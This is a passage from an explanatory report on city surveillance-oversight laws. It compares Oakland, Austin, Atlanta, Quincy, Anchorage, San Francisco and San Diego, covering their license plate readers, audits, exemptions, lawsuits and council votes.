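Oakland created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents fought plans for a citywide surveillance center. The commission reviews impact reports and use policies before the council votes, but, as in Berkeley, its advice is not binding.

In 2025 the commission voted 4 to 2 to recommend that the council reject a policy Oakland needed in order to connect private cameras to Flock. Brian Hofer, who had long chaired the commission, sued the city on November 18, the day a council committee first took up the Flock contract.

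The complaint alleged that the police had repeatedly broken state law by sharing license plate data with federal agencies, including the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, the complaint relied on audit logs that showed millions of unauthorized outside searches. Hofer has also accused the police of operating without policies and audits that the law requires.

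In December the council approved the contract 7 to 1 despite the lawsuit, after adding significant limits on other agencies' access to the data. Those limits addressed the lawsuit's main complaint, but the commission's opposition and the wider controversy over Flock may have influenced the council just as much. Oakland's experience suggests that an expert body can help improve a contract even when the council approves it over that body's objections.

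### Four ordinances from 2026

Four cities passed surveillance ordinances in 2026, and they differ most in which decisions they leave to elected officials.

| City | Date and vote | What elected officials control | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | April 23, 10–0 | Purchases, funding, new uses and data sharing for many technologies | Bans some tools |
| Atlanta, Georgia | December 7, 14–0 | Technologies in the highest of three risk levels | Put plate readers in the middle level before the vote |
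| Quincy, Massachusetts | November 9 | More oversight, with a public hearing before a contract with a new company | Passed as the police were replacing Flock |
| Anchorage, Alaska | November 4, 11–1 | Contracts that materially expand surveillance capability | Leaves detailed rules to the police |

Austin's law is the closest to the model bill. In February, a resolution, City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), ordered the city manager to draft the ordinance by April 23. The law is meant to give the public more notice, but FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* reports council member Marc Duchen's complaint that members new to the 17-page policy had basically three days to understand it. Duchen later joined the 10–0 vote for the ordinance, with one member absent, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a site that tracks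 the council.

City departments in Austin now need approval to buy, accept funding for or use many kinds of surveillance technology. They also need approval to use existing technology in a new way or share its data with another agency, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*. GovTech reported that departments must first prepare a privacy impact assessment, and City Cast Austin reported that they must give at least four weeks' notice before they plan to use the technology. The February resolution gave departments 270 days to develop their policies, up from 180 in an earlier draft. Supporters expected a proposal for cameras in parks to return to the council, which would be an early test of the new process.

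### Atlanta's three levels

Atlanta's Ordinance 26-O-1401 applies different rules to different technologies. *Atlanta approves three-tier review for police facial recognition* (DiRienzo, 2026) reported that the council passed it unanimously. According to the ACLU of Georgia, the version that went to the vote had three levels. Level one covered routine equipment, such as dashboard cameras and basic cameras at City Hall. Level two included license plate readers, gunshot detectors and new networks of public safety cameras. Level three included facial recognition, persistent tracking of individuals and AI that profiles people or predicts their behavior.

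Technologies in levels two and three needed an impact report and a use policy, but only level three needed a public hearing and the council's approval. The council would therefore not have to vote on every replacement body camera, but the ordinance itself would also not require a vote on new license plate readers, even though a dispute over plate readers had prompted the policy review. When council members debated the plan in November, they were choosing between public comment and full council approval for high-impact technology, according to Llerena (2026), in *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*.

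The ACLU of Georgia wanted a hearing and a vote on every contract or donation worth more than $20,000. That would cover most plate reader contracts, and donations matter in Atlanta because a private police foundation has helped pay for surveillance equipment, according to an op-ed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). But a rule based on price alone might have missed Berkeley's private-camera program, which would have cost nothing extra for four years.

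Atlanta's new law requires a public inventory of the city's surveillance technology (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*). It also creates an oversight panel and requires regular audits and annual reports (Focal News, 2026, *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance*). Only the audits can show whether officers have misused the technology. Before the vote, the ACLU of Georgia objected that residents would have to file records requests to see the audit findings and reports.

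After an earlier audit of 115,578 plate searches by Atlanta police, the department flagged 79 for further investigation, or fewer than one in a thousand. The city stressed that these were not confirmed violations. The low rate is mildly reassuring, but an officer tracking a former partner can enter a false but plausible reason, and a check of the log alone may not catch it. The police chief was due to present the findings of an investigation to a council committee the following week.

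### Quincy's hearing requirement

Quincy's police stopped using Flock cameras in October 2026 over privacy concerns and planned to switch to another system, according to WHDH's *Quincy to stop using Flock cameras; switch to different system* (2026). Residents who objected to license plate readers in general were not satisfied, and some rallied outside the council meeting on November 9. One said they didn't want the mayor to adopt new cameras "overnight."

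That night, the council passed an ordinance requiring the city to hold a public hearing before it can hire a new surveillance vendor (Boston 25 News, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*, 2026). The timing was good because the old cameras were off and the city was still considering what should replace them. But the hearing requirement only ensures that officials listen. Because it applies to new vendors, it could also miss a major change to an existing system, such as a software update that lets police search video by clothing.

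### What Anchorage proposed and what it passed

In September 2025 the Anchorage Assembly, the city's council, approved a five-year contract with Axon worth about $11.8 million. The contract gave the police a real-time crime center that could take up to 750 camera feeds, along with license plate readers and drones. The Assembly voted without the impact report and use policy that are supposed to inform such a decision. It also did not update the city's surveillance law at the same time, so the new tools were governed mainly by police policy.

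Three members of the Anchorage Assembly tried to fix this in August 2026 with *AO No. 2026-108* (2026). The draft would have written firm limits into city law, whereas the model bill mostly leaves matters such as retention to each technology's use policy. Police would have had to delete plate data and crime center video within 14 days unless they needed it for a case or a legal obligation. They could not have joined any outside surveillance data network, whether run by a company or another government, but they could still have exchanged records in a specific case.

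Under the draft, if a vendor added a tool after the police had bought a system, and the tool followed people from camera to camera or searched for them by appearance, the police would have had to switch it off where possible and tell the Assembly within ten days. Free trials would also have needed approval. The city's ombudsman or internal auditors would have checked the access logs every year. People whose data the city had misused could have sued for at least $10,000. The plate reader rules would have expired in 2031 unless the Assembly renewed them.

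On November 4, the Anchorage Assembly voted 11 to 1 to pass a substitute ordinance backed by Mayor Suzanne LaFrance, according to Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026). It requires the police to have written policies on who may use surveillance tools and how long they keep the data. The Assembly must approve any contract that would materially expand surveillance capability. By June 1 each year, the city must publish the number of plate reader hits, related arrests and investigations that used them. Hughes (2026) reported in *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* that the law also covers drones and AI programs.

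The fixed retention limit failed. The police already delete plate data after 14 days, but only under department policy, which the chief can change without a vote. The chief now has to tell the Assembly first. The police chief, Sean Case, told Assembly members that the city's plate readers were "not a pooled network." The August draft would have made that a legal requirement.

The longest debate was about whether police should need a warrant to search stored plate data. Assembly member Daniel Volland, citing the Oklahoma decision in *Kyle*, proposed allowing searches only with a warrant, with probable cause or in an emergency. The city's attorney, Eva Gardner, called that ruling "an outlier" and pointed out that it involved a multistate network, whereas Anchorage's readers are only on patrol cars and don't connect to any other plate reader system. Another member, Erin Baldwin Day, argued that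 police use plate searches to build the probable cause they need for a warrant. That was a fair objection to a strict warrant rule, but Volland's proposal didn't always require a warrant. The proposal failed 5 to 7.

Supporters of stricter rules won two changes in October. One made it easier to suspend a surveillance tool. The other concerned administrative warrants, which agencies can issue without a judge and immigration agents often use. Alaska News' *Anchorage Assembly amends proposed police surveillance rules, then runs out of time* (2026) reported that Assembly members agreed such a warrant was not enough for the police to share data that the rules otherwise protect.

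### Compliance across cities and the case against review

Researchers comparing cities have mostly studied the text of these laws. In *Local Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a white paper from a law school clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, Chivukula and Takemoto (2021) found that ordinances differ in the technologies they cover, their exemptions and their means of enforcement. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) studied Seattle in detail and surveyed five other cities. They described how the laws make cities explain their technologies and consult the public, but found the laws less suited to exposing problems in the algorithms those technologies use.

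Neither study systematically checks whether police file their reports on time or obey their use policies. Evidence on that comes mainly from individual cities, such as San Francisco, which audited its own law, and it is hard to compare. Berkeley's board checked documents before a purchase, while Atlanta's audit looked at searches officers had already made. A city that checks more carefully will also find more violations, so a long list of problems does not prove that its police are worse.

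Some opponents of surveillance reject approval ordinances. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, an activist group in Los Angeles, argues that they legitimize surveillance. It says the police learn to produce the right paperwork, the council votes yes, and a technology that might have provoked a public fight gets official approval. Oakland's Flock contract fits that description fairly well, and in Berkeley, months of criticism led to a better-written policy for the same program.

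Supporters mainly reply that where no such law exists, police buy the equipment anyway and residents hear about it later. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said Boston's law gave residents "a meaningful chance to debate and push back". In the law review article *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, Southerland (2023) goes further and argues that people who want to abolish police surveillance can use these laws to resist it.

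The reply is more convincing when the review comes before the city commits to a purchase. Berkeley's council could demand competing bids because it had not signed the new contract. Anchorage's Assembly was writing rules almost a year after agreeing to pay for the system, so a strict limit would have restricted something the city had already bought.

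## San Francisco: an approval law, its exemptions and a city audit

San Francisco's approval ordinance, Chapter 19B of the city's Administrative Code, dates from June 2019. Voters have since exempted several police tools from it. In October 2025 the Controller's Office, the city's auditor, published *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, which examines how well departments comply with the ordinance.

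### What Chapter 19B requires

The law defines surveillance technology much as the ACLU's model bill does. It specifically includes surveillance cameras and exempts 17 types of technology, including emergency dispatch systems. As under the model bill, a department needs approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, to acquire a surveillance technology or use one in a new way. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, it also needs approval to use one in a new place or to make an agreement to receive data regularly from someone else's equipment, but a detective can ask a shopkeeper for a single clip without approval.

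The supervisors approve a use policy for each technology by ordinance, which makes the policies harder to change than a police department's own rules, such as Anchorage's limit on keeping plate data. Departments are supposed to get the board's approval for new uses of technology they already have. In June 2026 the board approved the public works department's use of its drones to investigate illegal dumping, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026).

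Before buying information technology, a department must certify to the city's contracting office that it has determined whether Chapter 19B applies. If the chapter applies, an online form turns the department's answers into a draft impact report and a draft use policy. An advisory board then reviews these documents for the Committee on Information Technology, which guides the city's technology policy. The reviewers are all city employees, from agencies including the Controller's Office, whereas Berkeley uses volunteers.

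### The ban on facial recognition

San Francisco's 2019 law made it the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. They may not obtain, keep or use the software, or any information that came from it. This also makes it illegal for them to ask another police force to search its database for a face.

Most of the exceptions are practical. A department may own a phone with preinstalled face recognition if nobody can delete the feature or uses it. An employee who receives a match without asking for one does not break the law if the department logs it in its annual surveillance report.

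San Francisco's police admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, according to Biometric Update. They had asked neighboring forces to run the searches. Such violations are hard for the city to spot because the software and search records belong to another agency.

### Four hundred cameras around Union Square

A business group, the Union Square Business Improvement District, runs more than 400 cameras in the center of San Francisco. Operators can zoom the cameras remotely, and the software can tell a person from a car, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)* (2020). The group gave police access to the network for the Pride celebration in June 2019, a few weeks before Chapter 19B took effect, and again for the Super Bowl in February 2020.

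The police had access again in May and June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. An officer checked several times on a laptop for crowds forming in Union Square and found no activity. The supervisors had never approved this access. Three activists who had taken part in the protests sued that October.

The city relied on a grace period in Chapter 19B, which lets a department that was already "possessing or using" a technology when the law took effect keep using it until the supervisors pass an ordinance on its policy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco* records that in February 2022 a judge accepted that the access during Pride was enough to qualify. On that reading, the police could keep using the technology with no set end date because they had used somebody else's cameras for one weekend.

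While the activists appealed, the supervisors approved rules in September 2022 for live police access to private cameras. The vote was 7 to 4, and an amendment by Supervisor Hillary Ronen to remove much of the live monitoring failed 4 to 7, 48 Hills (2022) reported. Police must disconnect within 24 hours of getting access, according to the City and County of San Francisco. They may watch "significant events" live to decide where to place officers. EFF objected that this could cover almost any protest big enough to close a street.

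In *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), the California Court of Appeals dismissed the activists' appeal as moot because the supervisors had by then approved what the activists wanted a court to stop. The appeals court therefore did not rule on whether the police had broken the law in 2020.

The 2022 rules were a trial, due to expire after 15 months, in February 2024, unless the supervisors renewed them. The police were still filing reports under them for the first half of 2026, so the trial has evidently become more permanent. In those six months officers spent just under 41 hours watching live video, or less than 14 minutes a day on average, according to SFPD's *Quarterly Report* (2026). They made arrests for homicide, robbery and drug offenses, among others. This is far less viewing than the indefinite citywide surveillance that EFF had warned the rules would permit, though the total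 does not show whether officers watched any protests.

### What voters and supervisors took out

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which was meant to reduce this paperwork for the police. Chapter 19B no longer applies to the police department's fixed street cameras, which the city calls public safety cameras. The police chief can authorize one after a public hearing, without a vote by the supervisors. Proposition E also exempted body-worn cameras and the use of drones in vehicle pursuits. The auditors noted that these drones may use facial recognition, so the measure also created an exception to the 2019 ban.

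Another part of the measure, which could matter more in the long run, lets the police use any new surveillance technology for a year before they send the supervisors a policy for it. After that, they may keep using it unless the supervisors pass an ordinance rejecting the policy. Before 2024, the police needed the supervisors' approval before they could start using a new technology.

The exemption for street cameras has so far had little visible effect. By about mid-2026 the police had installed only seven of them, according to Gazetteer SF, compared with more than 400 Flock plate readers, which the supervisors had approved under Chapter 19B in 2023. The exempt cameras actually came with stricter rules:

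| | Public safety cameras (exempt from Chapter 19B) | Plate readers (approved under Chapter 19B) |
|---|---|---|
| Number, about mid-2026 | 7 | More than 400 |
| Public input on each location | A hearing nearby before the chief decides | None |
| Normal retention period | 30 days | One year |
| Sharing | Sergeants and above on an active criminal case; others need a court order | Other law enforcement agencies, as needed for an investigation |

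The police say the rules differ because plate readers capture only plates and vehicle details, and the city attorney's office adds that the readers don't record video. Both points are true, but neither explains why the police can put a camera that logs every passing car on a new corner without a hearing. An approval ordinance mainly controls the decision to adopt a technology. If the council approves a loose policy, the police can build a very large network under it without asking again.

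In December 2024 the supervisors simplified the procedure. Departments now file one combined report every two years instead of a yearly report on each technology. The technology committee no longer has to receive impact reports and develop the use policies. The supervisors also stopped requiring that proposed policies go to the mayor and city attorney before the board considered them, a step the auditors thought duplicated the normal legislative process.

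### What the auditors checked

Chapter 19B and a related section of the code required the Controller to audit departments' use of surveillance technology every year. The audit published in October 2025 covered annual reports for 2022 and 2023, and only those use policies approved before November 2023. The auditors therefore tested departments against the law as it was before Proposition E, although they also discussed the later changes.

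The auditors tested the approval process by examining one technology in each of 11 departments, chosen from the 22 with approved policies. They tested annual reporting by examining one technology in each of 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021. Both were convenience samples rather than random ones, so the results can't give a reliable error rate for the whole city.

Both tests were also mostly checks of documents. The law required the audit to cover whether departments operated within their approved policies, but the findings include no check of San Francisco's own access logs, so it could not have caught misuse by individual officers.

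The audit's most serious finding was a backlog of 31 technologies that were already in use when the law passed and still had no approved use policy by August 2024. San Francisco had approved 53 policies by then. The police owned 22 of the 31 technologies, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. Departments were supposed to propose policies for all their existing tools by December 27, 2019, and the committee gave them 90 more days, but the supervisors did not adopt the first policy until July 2021.

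City officials blamed the pandemic and a lack of staff. Both probably contributed, but the grace period must have too. A department may keep using an old tool until the supervisors vote on its policy, so it can keep using the tool without ever submitting one. Even a written proposal can move slowly. The committee reviewed the police department's draft policy on GPS trackers in September 2024, and the published version of SFPD's *Surveillance Technology Policy* still gives the date of the supervisors' review as "TBD".

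State law creates another gap because it prevents cities from obstructing investigations by district attorneys and sheriffs. Either office can exempt a technology from Chapter 19B by certifying in writing that compliance would interfere with its work. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's Office and 22 at the Sheriff's Department, and gave facial recognition software as an example at both. Chapter 19B therefore covers GPS trackers owned by the police and probation departments but not those owned by the sheriff.

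Most departments had not followed the approval procedure exactly, often because they posted documents on their websites late or not at all. The audit is inconsistent about how much this matters. The auditors wrote in one passage that such lapses deprived people of the chance to comment, but in another they saw no real harm because the supervisors post every draft ordinance on their own site. The second view seems right for someone who already follows the board's agenda, but less so for a resident who looks on the police website.

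### Reports that arrive on time and say little

All 12 annual reports in the second sample were on time. These reports are supposed to help supervisors judge whether a technology is worth its cost and its risk to privacy, but several were useless for that. The Fire Department said only that it had used its drones "according to policy". The homelessness department wrote that its security cameras had been effective in keeping shelter clients safe but gave no figures.

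The San Francisco police report on gunshot detectors gave the number of alerts but not how many were real. Nearby San Jose publishes that figure. In 2023 its system produced 270 alerts, of which 172 (64%) were real gunshots and 51 (19%) were false alarms. Of the 51 false alarms, 42 occurred before early July. San Jose's council members can use these figures to ask what changed that summer and whether the system is worth keeping, but San Francisco's supervisors don't have comparable figures for their own city.

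No one was responsible for sending back bad reports. The law gave the technology committee administrative duties but no authority to monitor compliance with the rules on emergency use, complaints or publication. The law also provided no extra money, so the committee assigned one full-time employee to run the whole program. San Jose, a city of similar size, had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team.

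So departments largely monitor their own compliance. If a resident complains about a violation, the department investigates and describes the outcome in its own report. If the department leaves the complaint out, the supervisors have no other way to learn of it.

A department may also use an unapproved technology when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, but it must stop within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60 days. The auditors found six such reports, all from the police. Four were on time, one was eight days late and one was 45 days late. The police said that one of the late reports was their first ever, and that staff hadn't been sure whether the law applied in the other case. Both explanations are believable, and two late reports out of six is not a serious failure. However, the auditors could count only the reports that departments had posted online, which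 the law does not require, so the figures would omit any emergency use that was never reported.

### San Jose's risk tiers

The auditors' main recommendation was that the city stop treating every technology alike. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same approval process as a drone capable of facial recognition. Only one employee does this work, so reviewing the counter leaves less time for reviewing the drone.

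San Jose's Digital Privacy Office first assesses the risk of each proposed use. It considers whether the use could harm people (by helping to punish them, for instance), whether the data can identify them, and whether they have had notice or given consent. The answers determine what happens next:

| Risk | What the department has to do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Usually nothing more | Privacy office |
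| Medium | Write a use plan with the privacy office and post it for public comment | Privacy office |
| High | The same, plus in-person meetings with residents and a published privacy review | Privacy office, after the city manager and council have reviewed it |

Departments with a use plan then report every year on measures set out in the plan. For its 2023 reports on plate readers and gunshot detectors, the privacy office also reviewed access logs to verify that the police had followed their plans. San Francisco could add a similar log review without adopting the tiers.

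As in Atlanta, a technology in the middle tier never needs a council vote. San Jose's system also did not prevent a dispute over license plate readers. EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025) describes a lawsuit over the city's readers, which collect millions of records a month. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to scale the program back, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). The changes included a 30-day limit on data retention, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*.

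San Francisco's supervisors rejected the recommendation. In their written response, they acknowledged that tiers could be more efficient, but said the technology committee had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice". They then explained that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for the sake of equity and consistency, which is the system the auditors had criticized. The supervisors also pointed out that the city had revised the law after Proposition E. This is a better argument, since the auditors had not tested the revised version. The auditors marked the recommendation "contested" and said they would return to it in a future audit.

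### Notice, 30 days, then a lawsuit

With no official monitor, outsiders have done much of the enforcement. Anyone affected by a violation can sue the city, but must first describe it in writing and give the city 30 days to correct it. If the city fails to, a court can order it to comply and to pay the legal costs of a person who sues and wins. This provision doesn't allow suits for damages, so it does little about violations that are already over. The Union Square case ended that way after almost three years.

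In June 2023 Secure Justice, a nonprofit, used the procedure to challenge the police backlog. Its notice alleged that the police had not submitted impact reports and use policies on time. The police could in theory have filed the missing documents within 30 days, but they could not have got them approved by then, because the supervisors have to wait at least 30 days after a proposal is introduced before they vote, and then vote again at a second meeting.

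Secure Justice sued in July 2024. Its complaint listed 42 instances in which the police had failed to give the required notice, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance*. It also alleged that police had used facial recognition through neighboring Daly City's police and a regional intelligence center. KALW (2024) reported that, according to the suit, the department's annual reports omitted some of these incidents. If that is true, it shows what can go wrong when a department is the only source of information about its own violations. It is unclear whether the case has produced a ruling or a settlement.

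Supervisor Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make such suits much more expensive to bring. He said the existing law encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". 48 Hills, which opposes the bill, replied that most of the $70 million the city has paid to settle police cases since 2010 was for deaths, violence and wrongful arrests. The bill was still pending in July 2026.

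Plaintiffs can also sue under laws other than Chapter 19B. In December 2025 a plaintiff filed a federal class action over San Francisco's license plate readers under the Fourth Amendment and state law, but dropped it a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*.

### Since the audit

The City Administrator's office, which oversees the technology committee, accepted the auditors' other five recommendations. It had already carried out one in September 2025 by formally naming the committee as the body that can issue standards under the law. The rest had deadlines in 2026:

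- By June 1, decide whether the committee has enough staff, and send the supervisors an analysis of other ways to run oversight.
- By July 1, publish rules or guidelines for departments.
- By September 30, tell departments to include enough information in their reports to show whether a technology is worth its cost and risk.

It is unclear whether the city met these deadlines. The committee amended its citywide drone policy on June 18, but that was a separate project. Even if the committee did everything it promised, the September guidance would only encourage better reports, because the recommendation included no penalty for bad ones.

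On July 14, 2026, the supervisors voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, would have the Controller audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that city attorneys had worked with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundant passages in the city's laws. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who opposed the ordinance, called the frequency of the audits "crucial to honoring civil liberties".

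Five years is a long time between surveillance audits. Lee Hepner, who helped write Chapter 19B, told the San Francisco Public Press that by the time auditors arrived, departments could have lawfully erased the data and the deadlines for suing could have passed. An interval longer than a year may still make sense, because the Controller was evidently not managing annual audits, and a thorough audit every few years might be more useful than a thin one every year.

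The Controller's auditors had counted plate readers among the police technologies with an approved policy. But when the police later audited actual searches of the city's Flock data, they identified 299 illegal ones over a year, according to results released around the middle of 2026. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, separately found that agencies in other states, including Georgia and Texas, had accessed the data 1.6 million times.

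The city decided to keep the cameras and announced new safeguards in the fall. EFF staff argued from the city's announcement, in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* (Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid, 2026), that the policy would not prevent actual harm. City officials say the policy will prevent misuse of the data, but Sturm (2026) pointed out in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar laws already existed and had not stopped the questionable searches. Zachary Schwartz of DeFlock SF, which campaigns against the cameras, wants someone outside the police department to do the audits. If the five-year schedule took effect and runs from the last audit, the Controller would not have to do another until 2030.

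## San Diego: five hundred streetlight cameras approved and then removed

San Diego has twice installed cameras in its streetlights and later turned them off. It bought the first network to study traffic, and the mayor shut it down in 2020 after a dispute over police use of the video. The city council approved the second network under an ordinance that resulted from that dispute, then voted on November 16, 2026, to end it.

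### Streetlights for traffic data

Around 2016, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. Its Sustainability Department wanted to tell residents about traffic and available parking spaces. The police took well over a year to realize that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees and opposes the cameras, reposted the piece from the San Diego Union-Tribune.

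In 2018 detectives began using the video in criminal cases, including a fatal shooting at a fried chicken restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man outside a jail, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy. But the city had presented the lights as a traffic project, and privacy groups wanted to know who could see the video.

In January 2020 a council committee unanimously rejected the Sustainability Department's proposed policy on the use of streetlight data, according to the City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*, an early draft of the surveillance law. Later that year Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras and sensors turned off. *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* (Wray, 2020) reports that in November the council unanimously backed two ordinances, one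 on surveillance technology and one creating a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board. Neither became law until 2022.

### What the TRUST ordinance requires

San Diego's surveillance law is the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. The version in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) broadly follows the ACLU's model bill.

A department that wants a new technology must hold a public meeting in every council district where it would use it. It must then send the board an impact report and a use policy before asking companies for bids. The board can support the proposal, suggest changes, object or take no position. The council does not have to follow the board's advice, and if the board takes no action for 90 days, the department can go to the council without it.

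The council applies the model bill's approval test and must also find that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. Departments that use an unapproved technology in an emergency must immediately report the use in writing to the council and the board.

Departments must report on each approved technology by February 1 every year. The board advises on whether to continue using it, and the council then decides whether to keep, change or rescind the use policy. This gives opponents a yearly chance to ask for a camera's removal without proving that anyone broke the law.

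The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance*, published in March 2026, advises departments to report software updates, even those the vendor made without being asked, because an update can change what a camera does. It recommends that auditors be independent of the staff they inspect and, in most cases, not be supervisors. It also warns departments not to treat a violation as isolated before checking for similar ones.

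The contract rules are fairly strong. The city may not sign a surveillance contract that conflicts with the ordinance or an approved use policy, and any conflicting term, including a nondisclosure clause, is void. The city must publish its surveillance contracts as far as the law allows. But once the council approves a policy, the city can sign further contracts without another review under the ordinance, unless they expand what the technology can do.

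City employees can sue the city if it punishes them for reporting violations, and the city can discipline a colleague who retaliates against them.

Members of the public can also sue if the city materially violates the ordinance or a use policy when surveilling them or handling their data. They can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. San Francisco's law offers no damages. But anyone suing San Diego must first submit a written claim, and the city has a defense if it corrects the violation within 30 days. A winner can recover no more than $15,000 in legal fees, which would not cover much of a contested case. Three residents, Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom, still sued in 2024 (*Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*). It is unclear how that case ended.

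### Exemptions and extra time

In June 2022, before the ordinance passed, the council exempted San Diego police officers who serve on federal task forces, Cities Today reported. David Nisleit, then the police chief, had said the law would force them to leave the task forces because federal agencies bar members from disclosing information about surveillance technology.

The city also gave itself more time to review the technology it already owned. In August 2023 the council unanimously added three years to the one year the original law allowed, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*. That moved the deadline for starting the review to September 9, 2026, after which departments need to submit only one tool a month. This is still firmer than San Francisco's grace period, because if San Diego's council takes up an older tool and has not authorized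 it within four meetings, the city must stop using it until the council does.

Two other exemptions caused trouble later. One covers software that police use to analyze data from approved or exempt technology, and the other covers technology for internal investigations of city employees.

The analysis exemption is probably why the police didn't tell the board when they signed a one-year contract in December 2025 for Flock Nova, a software platform from the plate reader company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the deal the following April after a public records request. The police said that Nova was exempt from review, that they had never used it and that they no longer planned to. They may have been right about the exemption, in which case the problem is that San Diego's ordinance, unlike Berkeley's, doesn't cover such software.

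The board's chair, Tim Blood, wanted its members to help decide what counts as surveillance technology, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). At the time, a department could decide this itself, and the board might never learn of the decision.

### The second network

In 2023 the police proposed new streetlight cameras, this time with license plate readers. The board recommended that the council reject the plate reader policy, according to DSA San Diego, a socialist group that had campaigned for the ordinance. The council approved the program anyway. Installation began in July 2024, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *San Diego Police Department* entry.

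The network covered about 500 locations. Ubicquia supplied the hardware, and Flock ran the plate readers. At full size, the two systems together cost just over $2 million a year, or $4,025 per unit.

The use policy set a 30-day retention period for plate data, unless the police saved a record as evidence in an active investigation. Officers could search the data only for law enforcement purposes, and the policy banned personal use, harassment and discriminatory targeting. Before acting on an alert, they had to check the plate by eye and confirm the alert in the FBI's national database. According to Flock Safety's *San Diego CA PD Transparency Portal*, the system detected plates and vehicles but not faces or people.

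Outside agencies could not search the data themselves. A California agency had to give its reason and a case number, and a San Diego employee would run the search and pass on the result. After December 2025 the policy also barred sharing with private entities, federal agencies and agencies in other states, in line with California's plate data law.

### What the yearly reviews turned up

The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* for 2025 is far more useful than the reports San Francisco's auditors criticized. It lists every outside agency that received license plate data and how many times each one received it.

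That year, the San Diego police ran 474 searches for 36 California agencies, including 133 for the county sheriff. That is far fewer than the unauthorized searches in Mountain View, where other agencies could search directly. The cities and periods differ, but requiring outside officers to ask someone else to run a search evidently cuts casual searching a great deal.

The police also ran 57 searches for federal and out-of-state agencies, including 17 for the Drug Enforcement Administration and three for Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. The police said that those three concerned human trafficking and crimes against children, and that none of the 57 concerned immigration. The department stopped such sharing in May 2025 after guidance from the state's justice department. An officer broke the new rule once, to help Arizona police with a domestic violence case, and received more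 training.

The reviews did lead the department to check its own use of surveillance technology more. On April 17, 2025, the board asked for more rigorous audits, and eight days later the police ordered quarterly audits of all their surveillance technology. A sergeant also started checking every week that each plate reader search had a valid case or incident number.

These weekly checks found only four suspected violations in a year with more than 244,000 searches. One was the Arizona search, and the other three involved invalid reasons in the search log. Officers may have been that careful, but the check was also narrow, because a valid case number doesn't show that the search was justified. The sergeant also administered the system, so the checks fell short of the independence that the board's guide recommends.

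The San Diego Police Department had to order officers repeatedly to enter proper case or event numbers. Its *Flock Metadata Documentation & SPLA Notifications* (2024) said that anyone who left out a number would lose access until they had retrained. In July 2025 the department issued another order, this time against vague references.

The log checks could not catch an error made in late 2025. Police were looking for an Alfa Romeo and a man who had brandished a gun in the Golden Hill neighborhood. They arrested Hugo Parra, a passenger in an Alfa Romeo, after a witness identified him and a plate reader search produced a hit. His lawyer says that Parra was five miles away at the time of the crime and that the camera recorded the hit before any police pursuit began. Parra spent nearly a month in jail, according to Times of San Diego's *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man* (2026).

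The department's rule about checking plates by eye protects drivers when the software misreads a plate, so it would not necessarily have helped Parra. According to the lawyer, the error was treating one Alfa Romeo as another, and the mistaken witness made the camera evidence look stronger than it was.

### The police case for the cameras

The police credited plate readers with helping in 361 cases in 2025, leading to 269 arrests and the recovery of 259 stolen vehicles and 12 guns. The readers helped solve nine of the city's 28 homicides and find four missing people. In one case, a man with a hatchet chased and rammed another driver, and an alert on his plate led detectives to him.

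The department says it counted a case only if the plate reader had a significant effect on the outcome, such as identifying the suspect's car. It estimates that the recovered property was worth about $3.2 million, more than twice the $1.45 million that the city paid for the readers and video cameras that year. The price was lower than normal because the vendor had not finished installing them. But some of the recovered cars would have turned up without a camera, so the comparison overstates the program's benefit.

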